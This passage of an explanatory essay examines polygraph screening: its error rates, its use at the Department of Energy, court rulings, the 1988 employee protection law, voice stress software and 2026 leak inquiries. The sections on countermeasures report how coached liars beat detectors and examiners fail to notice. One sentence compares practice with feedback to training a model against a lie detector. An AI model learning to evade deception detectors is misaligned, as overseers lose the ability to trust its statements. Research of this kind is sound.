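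Other researchers imitated screening by having volunteers commit an assigned transgression and then asking them general questions. In the first of three experiments that Gordon Barland, Charles Honts and a colleague reported in 1989, examiners failed to identify 66% of the guilty volunteers. In the second, examiners caught more of the guilty volunteers but had little success in working out which offence each had committed. Examiners in some other studies were better at this.

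The difficulty of locating the lie matters because examiners often question people further about the topic that seemed to trouble them. The National Research Council points out that if the chart does not reliably identify the topic, the examiner might as well choose it by tossing a coin. A spy who reacts strongly throughout the test could then be questioned about foreign travel and satisfy the examiner by admitting to an unreported holiday. The spy would go free even though the test had correctly detected deception.

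### How the validation studies removed false positives

The department mainly used the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, a comparison question test made for screening. The Department of Defense's polygraph institute ran three studies to validate and extend it. One met the committee's minimum standards and had excellent results for a screening test, with an AUROC of 0.90. In that study, the test caught about 85% of deceptive people and flagged about 22% of honest people.

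All three studies treated truthful volunteers who were wrongly flagged differently from liars who were correctly flagged. The researchers had told the deceptive volunteers to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so the examiner knew that a verdict was right if the flagged volunteer confessed and probably wrong otherwise. When a flagged volunteer did not confess, the examiner kept asking questions, partly to find another explanation for the strong reactions. If the examiner found one, the researchers could remove that volunteer from the study. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove the correctly flagged liars.

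Suppose a test flags 30 of 100 honest volunteers, and the researchers find explanations for 10 of the 30 and remove those 10 from the results. The study would report a false positive rate of 22% (20 of 90) instead of 30%. The true positive rate would not change, so the test would look more accurate than it is. These numbers are invented, and the real size of the bias is unknown. In an actual screening programme, the examiner can't rely on a prompt confession to tell the guilty from the innocent, because real spies have not agreed to confess.

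Even taken at face value, the study's figures imply that screening the imaginary workforce of 10,000 would flag about 2,200 loyal employees and eight or nine spies.

### Spies who passed

Agencies can avoid thousands of false alarms by setting a lenient threshold, and several seem to have done so. The National Research Council reports that only 290 of 8,784 people who took a Department of Defense counterintelligence polygraph, or 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. After the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for Moscow, it tested about 700 of its staff, and its director said that fewer than 1% still had unresolved results. The Department of Energy's programme also flagged few people. The Council's committee concluded that most spies would pass tests that flag so few people.

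It said that if Hanssen had taken this kind of test three times during 15 years of spying, he would probably have gone undetected long enough to do considerable damage, even without countermeasures. At the friendly threshold in the example above, each test has a 20% chance of catching a spy. If the three results were independent, he would have had a 51% chance of passing them all. The real chance would probably be higher, since whatever helped him pass the first test could help him again, and the 20% figure assumes an unrealistically accurate test.

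Other spies did take polygraphs and pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed the agency's tests in 1986 and 1991 and kept spying until his arrest in 1994. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed a polygraph in 1994 while she was spying for Cuba, and kept her access to secrets until 2001. These cases prove that a pass does not rule out espionage, but we can't infer from them how often spies pass, because nobody knows how many others the tests deterred or how many remain undiscovered.

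Experts can also disagree about whether someone passed, as they did in Wen Ho Lee's case. Stroh (2000) reported in *Are polygraph tests lying to us?* that Lee passed a Department of Energy polygraph in 1998 after denying that he had leaked secrets to China. An FBI expert later examined the same results and concluded that he had not told the truth. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national security information. The outcome therefore doesn't establish which expert read the chart correctly.

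When the National Research Council talked with polygraph and counterintelligence officials, it encountered a widespread belief that passing the test "cleared" a person of suspicion. The imaginary workforce shows why this is a mistake. One employee in 1,000 is a spy, and among those who pass at the friendly threshold, the figure is 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245. A pass should therefore reassure an official only slightly more than already knowing that spies are rare. At the suspicious threshold, about 1 in 4,200 of those who pass is a spy, but the test flags a sixth of the workforce.

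The committee worried more about overconfidence among security officials than among the people they tested. Overestimating the polygraph may make employees too frightened to leak secrets, but it may also lead officials to relax other precautions, such as reinvestigating staff regularly or watching for suspicious behaviour. An undetected spy would then have more freedom than before. A weak test can therefore make an agency less secure even if it performs better than chance.

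### Failed tests as a reason to investigate

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening forced the department to choose between falsely accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It found the test too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. If an agency used it anyway, the council advised treating a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

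Doctors often use imperfect tests in a similar way, though only occasionally for conditions as rare as espionage. For conditions that rare, either the screening test is far more accurate than the polygraph seems to be, or doctors have a more accurate follow-up test for the patients it flags. The follow-up test may be too expensive or invasive to give to everyone, but doctors can use it to find out which of the few flagged patients are sick. No such test existed for employees who failed a polygraph. Several techniques looked promising, including measurements of brain activity, but none had outperformed the polygraph. The committee also found no serious research on using several screening methods in sequence, although it saw good theoretical reasons to expect this to help.

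An agency that followed the advice would have to use ordinary investigation to find 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. Investigations take time, and an employee under suspicion may not be able to work normally in the meantime. The CIA had already run into this problem. A commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, reported in 2002 that the agency had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, which the commission said had "a devastating effect on morale".

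The Webster commission recommended that the FBI test only the staff who could do the most damage, and claimed this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that this was not strictly true. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms and the cost of investigating them. But unless the agency changes the threshold or finds a better test, each honest person tested is just as likely to fail, and each failed test is just as likely to be wrong.

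A separate commission on the Energy Department's laboratories, led by John Hamre, recommended using polygraphs sparingly for screening. It also proposed management and technical changes that would make espionage harder to commit and easier to notice. The committee preferred this approach because these changes limit the damage from spies that screening tests miss.

### What the department did with the advice

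The department first responded to the review in April 2003 by proposing to keep its existing polygraph rules. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He argued that keeping the rules was compatible with the review because the department used polygraph results only alongside other information and as a trigger for investigation. Cumming records Senator Jeff Bingaman's objection that such an inaccurate technique could produce a false sense of confidence, which might be the real danger to national security. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the committee that oversaw the department, called the system "too much an affront". Managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment.

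In September the department's deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of people subject to screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The department issued a revised proposal in January 2005. Of the ten sources that commented on it, only one supported the department's reliance on the polygraph.

The department's revised proposal read the review selectively, arguing that its conclusion about screening applied only to agencies that used the polygraph as the sole basis for decisions about access. The committee did accept that, if agencies were going to screen at all, a failed test could trigger an investigation. But it also warned about spies who pass, and that warning applies however carefully an agency handles the people who fail, because a pass triggers no investigation.

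In its final rule, the Department of Energy (2006) went further and ended general polygraph screening without a specific cause. It expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. It declined to abolish the polygraph altogether, on the grounds that Congress had told it to create a new polygraph programme and had known about the scientific controversy when it did so. The rule required a polygraph in five situations:

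- A counterintelligence evaluation raised concerns about an employee's or applicant's foreign connections.
- An employee was joining work that involved another agency, and that agency required a test.
- An employee was moving to another agency that requested one.
- The department had selected an employee at random.
- The department was investigating a specific incident.

The department had reduced screening but not ended it, since it still tested randomly selected employees who had given no cause for suspicion. It justified the random tests as a deterrent, citing the review's observation that predictable testing probably deters people less. This rationale avoids some of the objections to polygraph accuracy, but the tests still flag innocent people and miss spies at the same rates as before.

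As of August 2026, the system remains much the same. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years for employees in the most sensitive positions, and lets the department add a polygraph in the situations above. An employee who refuses a specific-incident test generally loses access to the protected information.

*Limits on use of polygraph examination results*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that covers failed and inconclusive tests, closely follows the committee's advice. The department may not punish an employee or recommend against access solely because of such a result, or use the result in place of any other required investigation. These limits do not apply to a pass. The department may waive its own polygraph for someone who has successfully completed another agency's within the previous five years, but this does not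 waive the rest of the counterintelligence evaluation.

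## Experiments that trained people to beat the polygraph

The accuracy estimates in the 2003 review apply to people with no training in countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to change a test's result. A spy could well have had such training. Psychologists have tried to measure how much difference it makes by coaching volunteers before a test about a mock crime.

### Coached volunteers

In 1994 Charles Honts, David Raskin and John Kircher published an experiment with 120 people, of whom 20 were innocent of a mock crime and 100 were guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty people to use mental or physical countermeasures during a comparison question test, and left the other 20 untrained. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) reports that about half of the people with expert training beat the test in this and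 related experiments. It also reports that in four earlier experiments, no guilty person who tried to beat the test without training had passed.

A research assistant did the coaching, which was meant to imitate how a hostile intelligence service might prepare an agent. The coaching was slight by that standard, and the National Research Council noted that these experiments involved very short training periods.

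The concealed information test is also vulnerable to countermeasures. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996), Honts, Devitt and colleagues tested 40 people about a mock crime and offered all of them money for a truthful result. Some of those who knew the secret details learned how the test worked and trained in a countermeasure, while others received no information. Both kinds of countermeasure reduced the test's accuracy, physical ones more than mental ones. The test's tighter logic protects innocent people, but a guilty person can still beat it by altering the responses that the examiner compares.

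Other research on mental countermeasures is less consistent. The National Research Council cited two studies in which some of them reduced accuracy and two in which the effects were fairly weak. It noted that most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts and his colleagues, and it wanted other laboratories to confirm their findings. Their studies began with *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (1982), a thesis for which Honts tested 48 psychology students and coached two of the three guilty groups. Relying on one research group is a weakness, although Honts is a prominent defender of the comparison question test and had no obvious motive to exaggerate how easily people can beat it.

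### Attempts without training

Many people try to beat the test without any coaching. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, examined 65 people from four mock-crime experiments, all of whom could earn cash by passing. Afterwards, 60% of the guilty participants said they had used a mental or physical countermeasure (65% according to the 2001 paper). Independent evaluators judged 80% of all participants correctly and 3% incorrectly, with the rest inconclusive, and further analysis found no effect of countermeasures on the results.

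The scoring method helps explain this. A change that affects all of a person's responses alike has little effect on the difference between their responses to relevant and comparison questions. At worst, it makes the result inconclusive.

In the larger 2001 experiment, Honts and colleagues recruited 192 people through newspaper advertisements, had half of them steal an envelope containing a dollar, and promised everyone a dollar for passing. About 90% of the guilty participants reported trying at least one countermeasure, but these again had no significant effect on their scores.

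Among the innocent participants, 46% had also tried a countermeasure to look more truthful, whereas none had in the 1988 study. Those who tried one had an average score of −3.9, while those who did not averaged +4.6, and negative scores count towards deception. The researchers concluded that the attempts had backfired. But participants decided for themselves whether to try a countermeasure, and nervous people may have been more likely both to try one and to react strongly to an accusation. If so, some of the difference would have existed without the countermeasures. The researchers' explanation is still plausible, because the National Research Council cites other evidence that some countermeasures make innocent people look more deceptive.

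### Information and practice

In the experiments above, coached volunteers received both an explanation of the test and help in beating it, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. In an earlier experiment, researchers at the University of Utah tried to separate their effects. *Effects of Information and Practice on Detection of Deception* (Rovner, Raskin and Kircher, 1978) describes the experiment briefly, and *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception For Subjects With Prior Knowledge* (Rovner, 1986) gives the details.

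Of the 72 men who took part, 36 stole a ring from a secretary's office and 36 only heard that there had been a theft. Each could earn a $10 bonus by appearing truthful. The researchers divided them into three groups of 24, with 12 guilty and 12 innocent men in each:

- The first group waited for 40 minutes.
- The second group spent the 40 minutes with a notebook and a recording that explained the theory of the test, the responses that examiners score and a range of possible countermeasures.
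- The third group received the same information and then took two practice tests. After each one, the men could look at their own charts and discuss with an experimenter how well they had done.

Practice with feedback is the closest human counterpart to training a model with a lie detector, because the learner finds out how each attempt affected the detector.

An examiner then gave everyone a comparison question test, and a third experimenter scored the charts. Neither knew who was guilty or which treatment each person had received.

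| | No information | Information only | Information and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Guilty men who passed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Innocent men who failed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Inconclusive results | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Information alone made no difference to the verdicts, although the men had understood a good deal of it. In a questionnaire after the test, 16 of the 24 men in the information group could tell the relevant questions from the comparison questions, compared with 2 of the 24 who had been left to wait. The men who also practised did no better (15 could), so practice must have worked in some way other than improving their understanding of how the test was built.

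Rovner attributed the effect to the combination of information and feedback. An earlier study had found that people who had merely taken polygraph tests before were no harder to judge. But no group in Rovner's experiment practised without the information, so the experiment can't show whether practice alone would have been enough.

A total score of +6 or more counted as truthful, and −6 or less as deceptive. Guilty men who received only information averaged −10.9, and those who also practised averaged −5.7. For innocent men, the averages were +15.2 and +5.6. Practice moved both groups towards zero, but only the change among innocent men was statistically significant. The test became less accurate mainly because the scores of guilty and innocent men were closer together, and only partly because a few liars learned to pass.

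Countermeasures probably do not explain what happened to the innocent men, since only one of the 12 who practised reported using any. They had already faced nearly the same questions twice that day, so the comparison questions may have provoked weaker reactions. It is also unclear what the three guilty men who passed had learned. All three reported using countermeasures, but they had no single one in common, and 22 other guilty men tried countermeasures and did not pass.

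A later study, *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test* (Honts and Alloway, 2007), gave people much longer with the information. It divided 40 participants into four equal groups: guilty or innocent, informed or uninformed. The informed groups had a week with a book that described the comparison question test in detail and discussed countermeasures. Everyone then took the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, the main format the Department of Energy used to screen its staff. The book had no significant effect on the test's accuracy. Participants who said they had used countermeasures were more likely to appear deceptive.

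Both experiments were small. None of the 12 informed guilty men in the Utah study passed, but if the true pass rate were 22%, a group of 12 would still have no passes about one time in 20. The two studies are reasonable evidence that reading about the test gives no large benefit, but they could easily have missed a small one. The main evidence that such information helps is anecdotal. The psychologist David Lykken, a critic of the polygraph, claimed that information he gave to a prisoner in Ohio had enabled other inmates to beat tests easily.

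### Whether examiners notice

Polygraph examiners commonly say they can recognise countermeasures from an examinee's behaviour or chart. Honts and colleagues tested this in 2001. They gave the charts of all 192 participants to three instructors from the Department of Defense's polygraph institute, who rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that each person had used a countermeasure.

The instructors' ratings had an average correlation of −0.01 with what the participants reported, which is no better than guessing. Their average correlation with each other was only 0.27. Counting any rating above the midpoint as an accusation, the three instructors made only 44 accusations in 576 judgements, although two-thirds of the participants had tried to beat the test. The instructors saw only the charts, and an examiner in the room might notice more. However, the experienced examiners in the 1988 study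 also failed to detect untrained attempts.

Examiners also had trouble spotting the countermeasures people had been trained to use. According to the National Research Council, a 1987 study by Honts and his colleagues suggested that examiners could detect them, but examiners did poorly in later work, including the 1994 experiment. Motion sensors may help with some physical countermeasures. The council found no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones, and no research on whether training examiners would improve their performance.

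A mistaken accusation matters because examiners have traditionally treated countermeasures as proof of lying. In an Ohio court case in 1999, a police polygraph examiner testified that people use them "for one reason, and that's to cover deception". The 2001 results contradict him. Of the 44 accusations, 21 were against innocent people, and half of all participants were innocent, so an accusation was almost no evidence of guilt. Honts and colleagues recommended that examiners stop equating countermeasures with deception.

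Several agencies nevertheless told the National Research Council that they might treat employees who appeared to use countermeasures as if they had failed the test. This would be a poor way to find spies even if countermeasures could be detected perfectly. Suppose that all 10 spies in the imaginary workforce of 10,000 used countermeasures, and that loyal employees used them as often as the innocent participants did in 2001. A perfect detector would flag about 4,600 loyal employees along with the 10 spies. The council warned against assuming that countermeasures are as common in the field as in the laboratory, but the spies would be a small minority of those flagged even if loyal employees used countermeasures at one-twentieth of that rate.

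### From volunteers to spies

Little depended on the outcome of any of these experiments, which is the most obvious objection to them. Rovner expected the fear of real consequences to weaken the effect of training, and thought his results were probably an upper limit on that effect. In the later experiments, about half of the coached liars passed, compared with 3 of the 12 in Utah, so the results exceeded his limit. High stakes also give people a reason to practise longer and examiners a reason to watch more closely. The National Research Council concluded that the effects could be larger or smaller in real examinations than in the laboratory.

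Defenders of the polygraph also argue that few people can get the kind of coaching that worked. Honts and colleagues considered hands-on training by an expert the only demonstrated threat, and said that training someone who meant to subvert the legal system would be unethical and probably illegal. Rovner thought a suspect would need help from a competent examiner, who would break the profession's code of ethics by giving it. Some people did offer to sell methods of beating the test, and the US government later prosecuted one countermeasures instructor. Still, the argument is fairly persuasive for ordinary criminal suspects.

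This argument is much less persuasive for spies. A foreign intelligence service has the time and money to train its agents, and American codes of ethics do not bind it. The people most likely to have expert coaching are therefore the ones a screening programme most needs to catch. In the imaginary workforce, the suspicious threshold flagged about 200 loyal employees for each spy it caught. If training let half of the spies who would have been caught pass, the test would flag about 400 loyal employees for each spy it caught, because it would still flag the same loyal employees.

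Better scoring might catch more trained people. *A Criticism of Honts' Testimony on Countermeasures*, a page on the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, describes a court case in which Honts testified that only about 15% of trained people beat the test when a computer analysed their responses. The government's experts reportedly did not dispute the research. That would be a large improvement on half, but the figure is second-hand and does not measure how people would do after practising against the software and seeing its scores. The National Research Council was also unconvinced by computer scoring, because researchers had not tested the programs widely enough to give confidence that they were more accurate than traditional methods.

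The council concluded that people can consciously alter every signal the polygraph measures, and that there was enough evidence "to justify concern that successful countermeasures may be learnable". It knew of no study that had tested how well countermeasures work against examiners who systematically try to detect and deter them.

The research also explained little about why countermeasures succeed or fail. Most experiments recorded whether people passed without first checking whether the countermeasure had changed their bodily responses as intended. Researchers had not tried to identify the physiological pattern that each countermeasure produces. The National Research Council thought such patterns very likely existed, and that finding them would make examiners' claims to detect countermeasures much more credible.

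The most important gap was that none of the published experiments had studied people with strong motives and extensive training. The council asked the relevant federal agencies for any classified research on countermeasures, and some of its members attended a classified briefing, but they learned of no such research.

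## Why institutions kept using weak lie detectors

By the 1980s, private businesses gave far more polygraph tests in the United States than police forces or intelligence agencies did. The American Polygraph Association estimated that private industry gave 98% of all tests. *Polygraph Testing* (1987), a briefing for Congress, reports that private companies tested about two million job applicants and employees in 1985, three times as many as in 1975. About three-quarters were applicants.

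Employers mainly wanted to stop staff from stealing. The briefing cites estimates that businesses lost $40 billion to $50 billion a year to employee theft, while a test cost about $50 to $60. But examiners often gave applicants the older format, which compares relevant questions only with neutral ones. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA, found that researchers had barely studied this format.

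### The hearings of 1987

*Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force* (1987), the House Committee on Education and Labor's record of two hearings, includes an account by Michael Darby, who managed a jewellery shop in Georgia. After thefts at another branch, the company decided to test staff at its remaining Atlanta-area branches, whether or not anything was missing there. Darby signed a form saying he was taking the test voluntarily, although he understood that he would lose his job if he refused. After two and a half hours, an examiner told him to confess or be fired, and made him write down what he knew about his colleagues, including gossip about drug use outside work. He then took another test and passed. The company fired two of his staff who had long, good records.

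Georgia already regulated polygraph examiners, and one congressman wanted to make its rules a national model. Darby could have complained to the state's polygraph board, but he feared losing his job if he did.

John Beary, a doctor who testified for the American Medical Association, described a demonstration broadcast in 1986 by the television programme *60 Minutes*. The programme hired three polygraph firms to find out which of three employees had taken a missing camera. All three employees were telling the truth, but each firm heard a hint about a different one, and each examiner named the employee in the hint as the thief. If the examiners had chosen at random, all three choices would have matched the hints about one time in 27. The three examinations show a real danger that a hint will decide the result, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

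The psychologist Edward Katkin gave the committee a calculation much like the one the National Research Council later made about spies. He assumed that 100 of 1,000 employees were dishonest and that the polygraph judged 85% of people correctly. It would then flag 85 dishonest employees and 135 honest ones, so 61% of the people it flagged would be innocent, even though theft is much more common than espionage.

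The Department of Justice opposed a federal ban, arguing that states should regulate polygraphs. Twelve states already prohibited private employers from using them, according to Pat Williams, the congressman who introduced the bill. Another ten let employers request a test but not require one. Williams said that companies avoided these laws by sending workers to a neighbouring state for the test, or by pressing them to volunteer. This was a strong argument for a federal law, since a state can't easily stop an employer from testing people elsewhere.

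### What the 1988 act banned

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* made it illegal for most private employers in the U.S. to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, use the results of one, or punish anyone for refusing. An employer who violates it faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the worker can sue. Workers cannot sign these rights away in advance, so a form like Darby's would no longer protect the company.

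The act lets an employer request a polygraph test during an investigation of a specific loss, such as a theft. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that person and explain why in writing. The employer still needs additional evidence to dismiss someone over the test result or a refusal to take the test. Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may also test some job applicants, but a failed test cannot be their only reason for rejecting one.

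These rules fit the evidence about polygraphs fairly well, because they stop most screening and mainly allow tests where there is a known event and an independent reason for suspicion. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the act eliminated 85% of the tests then given. But anything an employee says during a permitted test can count as the additional evidence, so employers still have a reason to use the polygraph to get admissions.

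The act does not apply to federal, state or local government as an employer. Stewart McKinney, a congressman who had introduced tougher bills, told the committee that a total ban was politically impossible. *Polygraph Testing* says the usual rationale for similar exemptions in state laws is that some public employees handle confidential documents, and testing might find or deter leakers. It also notes that public employees may be able to use constitutional protections that do not cover private workers.

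The best argument for the exemption is that a spy can do far more damage than a dishonest shop assistant, so the government has more reason to accept false alarms. But spies are much rarer than thieves, so a larger share of the accusations will be false. The danger from spies also doesn't explain why Congress exempted every local authority, including those with no secrets to protect. Steve Gunderson, another member of the committee, thought it was hypocritical to ban testing by private companies entirely while leaving the government completely free to test.

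### The polygraph in court

American courts had been sceptical of lie detectors since the 1920s. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) describes the case of James Frye, who confessed to murdering a doctor and then retracted his confession. William Marston, who invented the blood-pressure test for deception, examined Frye and concluded that he was innocent. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

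In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that a scientific technique must have "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The court found that Marston's test did not yet have this standing among physiologists and psychologists. Under this rule, Marston had to convince other experts, however confident he was in the test himself.

In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced the Frye rule in federal courts with a more flexible one, under which judges decide whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable. *Frye's Backstory* counts 29 states that still excluded polygraph evidence entirely and 15 that admitted it only if both sides had agreed to this before the test. Only New Mexico admitted it routinely.

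In the most revealing case, the government had conducted the examination itself. Edward Scheffer, an airman, was working as an informant for Air Force investigators, who gave him a urine test and then a polygraph. The examiner found no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the urine sample contained methamphetamine. Scheffer said he had not taken it knowingly and wanted to use the polygraph result in his defence, but a military rule banned all polygraph evidence.

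In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on polygraph evidence. Justice Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". Scheffer had argued that the Defense Department must consider polygraphs reliable because it used them so much. Thomas replied that the department used them mainly to screen staff, which had less severe consequences than using them as evidence in a criminal trial. Four justices agreed with the outcome but doubted that a total ban was wise. Justice Kennedy wrote for them that the government's extensive use of polygraphs for security decisions was inconsistent with its argument in court that they were inaccurate.

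Thomas's distinction is reasonable if agencies treat a failed test only as a lead, because investigators can follow up leads that are too weak to prove guilt. It is less convincing when a failed test can stall a career for years, as happened at the CIA. The distinction also leaves the polygraph most widely used in screening, where the evidence for its accuracy is weakest. An employee who fails a screening test usually has nobody to challenge the test for them, as an opposing lawyer could in court.

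### Admissions and fake machines

At the 1987 hearings, a Justice Department official asked why so many businesses would pay for polygraphs and risk antagonising their staff if the tests were useless. One answer is that a test can be useful without being valid. Even if it doesn't measure deception, it can still have other effects, such as producing confessions or acting as a deterrent.

Orkin, a pest control company, made a good case that screening with polygraphs was useful. It needed customers to trust the technicians it sent into more than 1.5 million homes. Its security consultant, Nester Macho, testified that employee theft and crimes against customers had fallen substantially since it began screening applicants in 1976. In February 1987 the company rejected 154 applicants because of things they admitted before the polygraph test. But Macho also said that 38% of the 951 applicants that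 month got through screening even though examiners had judged them borderline or deceptive, so the admissions seem to have mattered more than the charts. Orkin also checked driving records and used psychological tests, so the fall in crime may not have been due to the polygraph at all.

Beary called the polygraph an "electronic scarecrow" and said it didn't matter whether anyone had plugged it in. He added that many job applicants admit to stealing from previous employers if a written form asks them. To know what the polygraph contributes, an employer would need to compare it with both an ordinary interview and a fake machine.

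In what psychologists call a bogus pipeline, the interviewer connects someone to an inert device and convinces them that it can detect lies. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to a bogus pipeline. It argued that any technique will probably be useful if people believe that it usually catches liars and that failing it has serious consequences. This doesn't prove that a fake would work equally well, because there was no direct scientific evidence about the polygraph's usefulness either way. But a long list of confessions can't show that the machine detects lies, since people may confess only because they believe it does.

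Admissions can still be valuable to an investigator. If an employee admits to taking documents home, investigators can look for them regardless of whether the chart was accurate. Deterrence is harder to measure, but a person who expects to be caught may decide not to steal or spy. These are the strongest arguments for polygraph screening, and the National Research Council accepted that they might justify it in some circumstances.

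Neither argument gives an agency any reason to trust someone who passes. Fear can also produce bad information, as when Darby wrote down gossip to save his job.

The council predicted that evidence against a technique's validity would eventually make it less useful, because people would stop believing in it. This seems right in principle, although critics had attacked the polygraph for decades without persuading most agencies to give it up. The people with the most to hide are also the most likely to study the evidence, so many ordinary employees could still believe in the polygraph after it has stopped deterring spies.

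### Voice stress analysis in a jail

Voice stress analysis software looks for signs of stress in a person's voice and needs no sensors on the body. It is cheaper and quicker to use than a polygraph and works on recordings. One manufacturer said more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies used its product.

The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes a test of two popular voice stress programs in an Oklahoma jail. The institute, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid for the study. Researchers asked 319 men, all arrested within the previous day, whether they had recently used marijuana, cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP. Each man then gave a urine sample, so the evidence of who had lied did not depend on a confession or on the detector's result. That dependence is a major weakness of polygraph field studies. Both manufacturers had approved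 the questions and the test format.

| | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Voice Stress Analyzer | 8% | 10% |
| Layered Voice Analysis | 21% | 5% |
| Average reported by the researchers | 15% | 8.5% |

The researchers put the programs' overall accuracy at about 50%, no better than a coin toss. If 140 of 1,000 answers were lies, software performing at the average rates would catch 21 lies, miss 119, and wrongly flag 73 honest answers. The full report, *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting*, adds that experts and novices often read the same output differently. The correlation between their readings ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the drug.

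However, the men seem to have lied less because they believed in the software. The researchers told them that a computer program would detect deceptive answers, and 14% lied about recent drug use, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail that did not use the software. Both groups knew they would give a urine sample, so the urine test alone does not explain the difference.

If the whole difference was due to the software, then for every 100 men, belief in it stopped 26 from lying, and the software itself caught about two of the 14 who still lied. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The earlier survey took place between 1998 and 2004 and lasted 20 minutes instead of five, and either difference could have affected how honestly the men answered. In a better experiment, researchers would tell people at random that the software was on or off.

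The National Institute of Justice suggested that police might find voice stress software useful in investigations, but it also mentioned reports of false confessions and wondered whether the effect on honesty would fade as people heard about the results. Private employers cannot use the software this way, because the 1988 act treats voice stress analysers as lie detectors and its exemptions for private companies cover only polygraphs. Police can still use it, even though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for polygraphs.

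### Who checks the detector

An agency that judges its polygraph programme by the number of admissions will usually think the programme is successful. Examiners see every confession but seldom learn about their mistakes. Katkin told Congress he thought most examiners had sincerely convinced themselves that they could read the charts, and were not frauds.

Federal agencies did not keep the records needed to calculate the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council also found essentially no evidence about whether a polygraph improves on what an agency can learn in other ways. An agency could use the test for decades without discovering whether background checks alone would have worked as well.

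The agencies that relied on the polygraph also paid for most of the research on it. There is a practical case for this, because outside researchers can't easily test people with access to secrets. But the National Research Council found that polygraph research had developed in relative isolation from the sciences it depended on and had benefited little from their progress. Zaid (2001), a lawyer who criticised the federal programmes in testimony to Congress, argued that policy had driven the science. The council, however, later found no clear sign that funding affected the published results.

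The jail study shows that an independent test was possible for at least some questions. Its researchers did not work for the manufacturers, and they chose lies that a urine test could check. No such test exists for espionage, but an agency could at least begin with questions that records can settle, such as whether an applicant has a criminal conviction.

The government also prosecuted Doug Williams, who taught people to beat the polygraph. Williams had worked as an examiner before deciding that the tests were unreliable and harmful. He spent decades campaigning against them and sold training in how to pass. In 2012 and 2013, undercover federal agents told him they wanted to lie in polygraph tests to conceal crimes and keep government jobs, and he agreed to train them. In 2015 a court convicted him of mail fraud and witness tampering and sentenced him to two years in prison.

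Williams was on trial for helping people who had told him they planned to deceive federal investigators, not for criticising the polygraph. An agency could reasonably want to stop this whatever it thought of the test's accuracy. Experiments suggest that expert coaching can help liars pass, so limiting it may also keep the polygraph more accurate for ordinary suspects. But the prosecution could not stop a foreign intelligence service from training its own agents, and it did not establish how well Williams's methods worked or how often trained people were already passing.

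### Leak inquiries in 2026

The CIA and the National Security Agency have required job applicants to take polygraphs since at least 1987, and the Department of Energy still tests some nuclear staff. Federal agencies also use polygraphs to look for people who talk to journalists. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI tested staff in leak inquiries.

The largest recent case is at the Pentagon. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reported in September that investigators had tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. The investigators were looking into leaks about weapons stockpiles, and they tested some of the highest-ranking officials in the armed forces, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Schneid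 (2026), in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, saw the tests as a sign of how far the department would go to stop leaks.

A leak inquiry is a better use of the polygraph than general screening because the examiner can ask about a known event, and only a limited number of people had access to the information. Suppose exactly one of 50 people is the leaker, and the test has the error rates of the "suspicious" threshold in the earlier example about spies. It would have an 80% chance of flagging the leaker, but would also flag about eight innocent people. A flagged person would have roughly a 9% chance of being guilty, compared with 0.5% in the spy example. That might help investigators decide whose phone records to examine first, but it would be a poor reason to remove someone from a job.

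Senior officials are also hard to test about leaks, as the House committee heard in 1987. In 1982, the White House had looked for the source of a *New York Times* story about a British spy. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, denied being the source and failed the polygraph twice. He then appealed to the newspaper's publisher, who broke with normal practice and told President Reagan that McFarlane was not the source. McFarlane kept his job and became national security adviser a year later. The examiners reportedly explained that it was hard to get reliable results about leaks from officials who sometimes had to talk to the press.

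This false positive became known only because the one organisation that knew the truth agreed to reveal it. Journalists normally refuse, since clearing innocent people one by one would eventually expose the source. In most leak inquiries, then, neither the official nor the examiner can find out whether a failed test was wrong.

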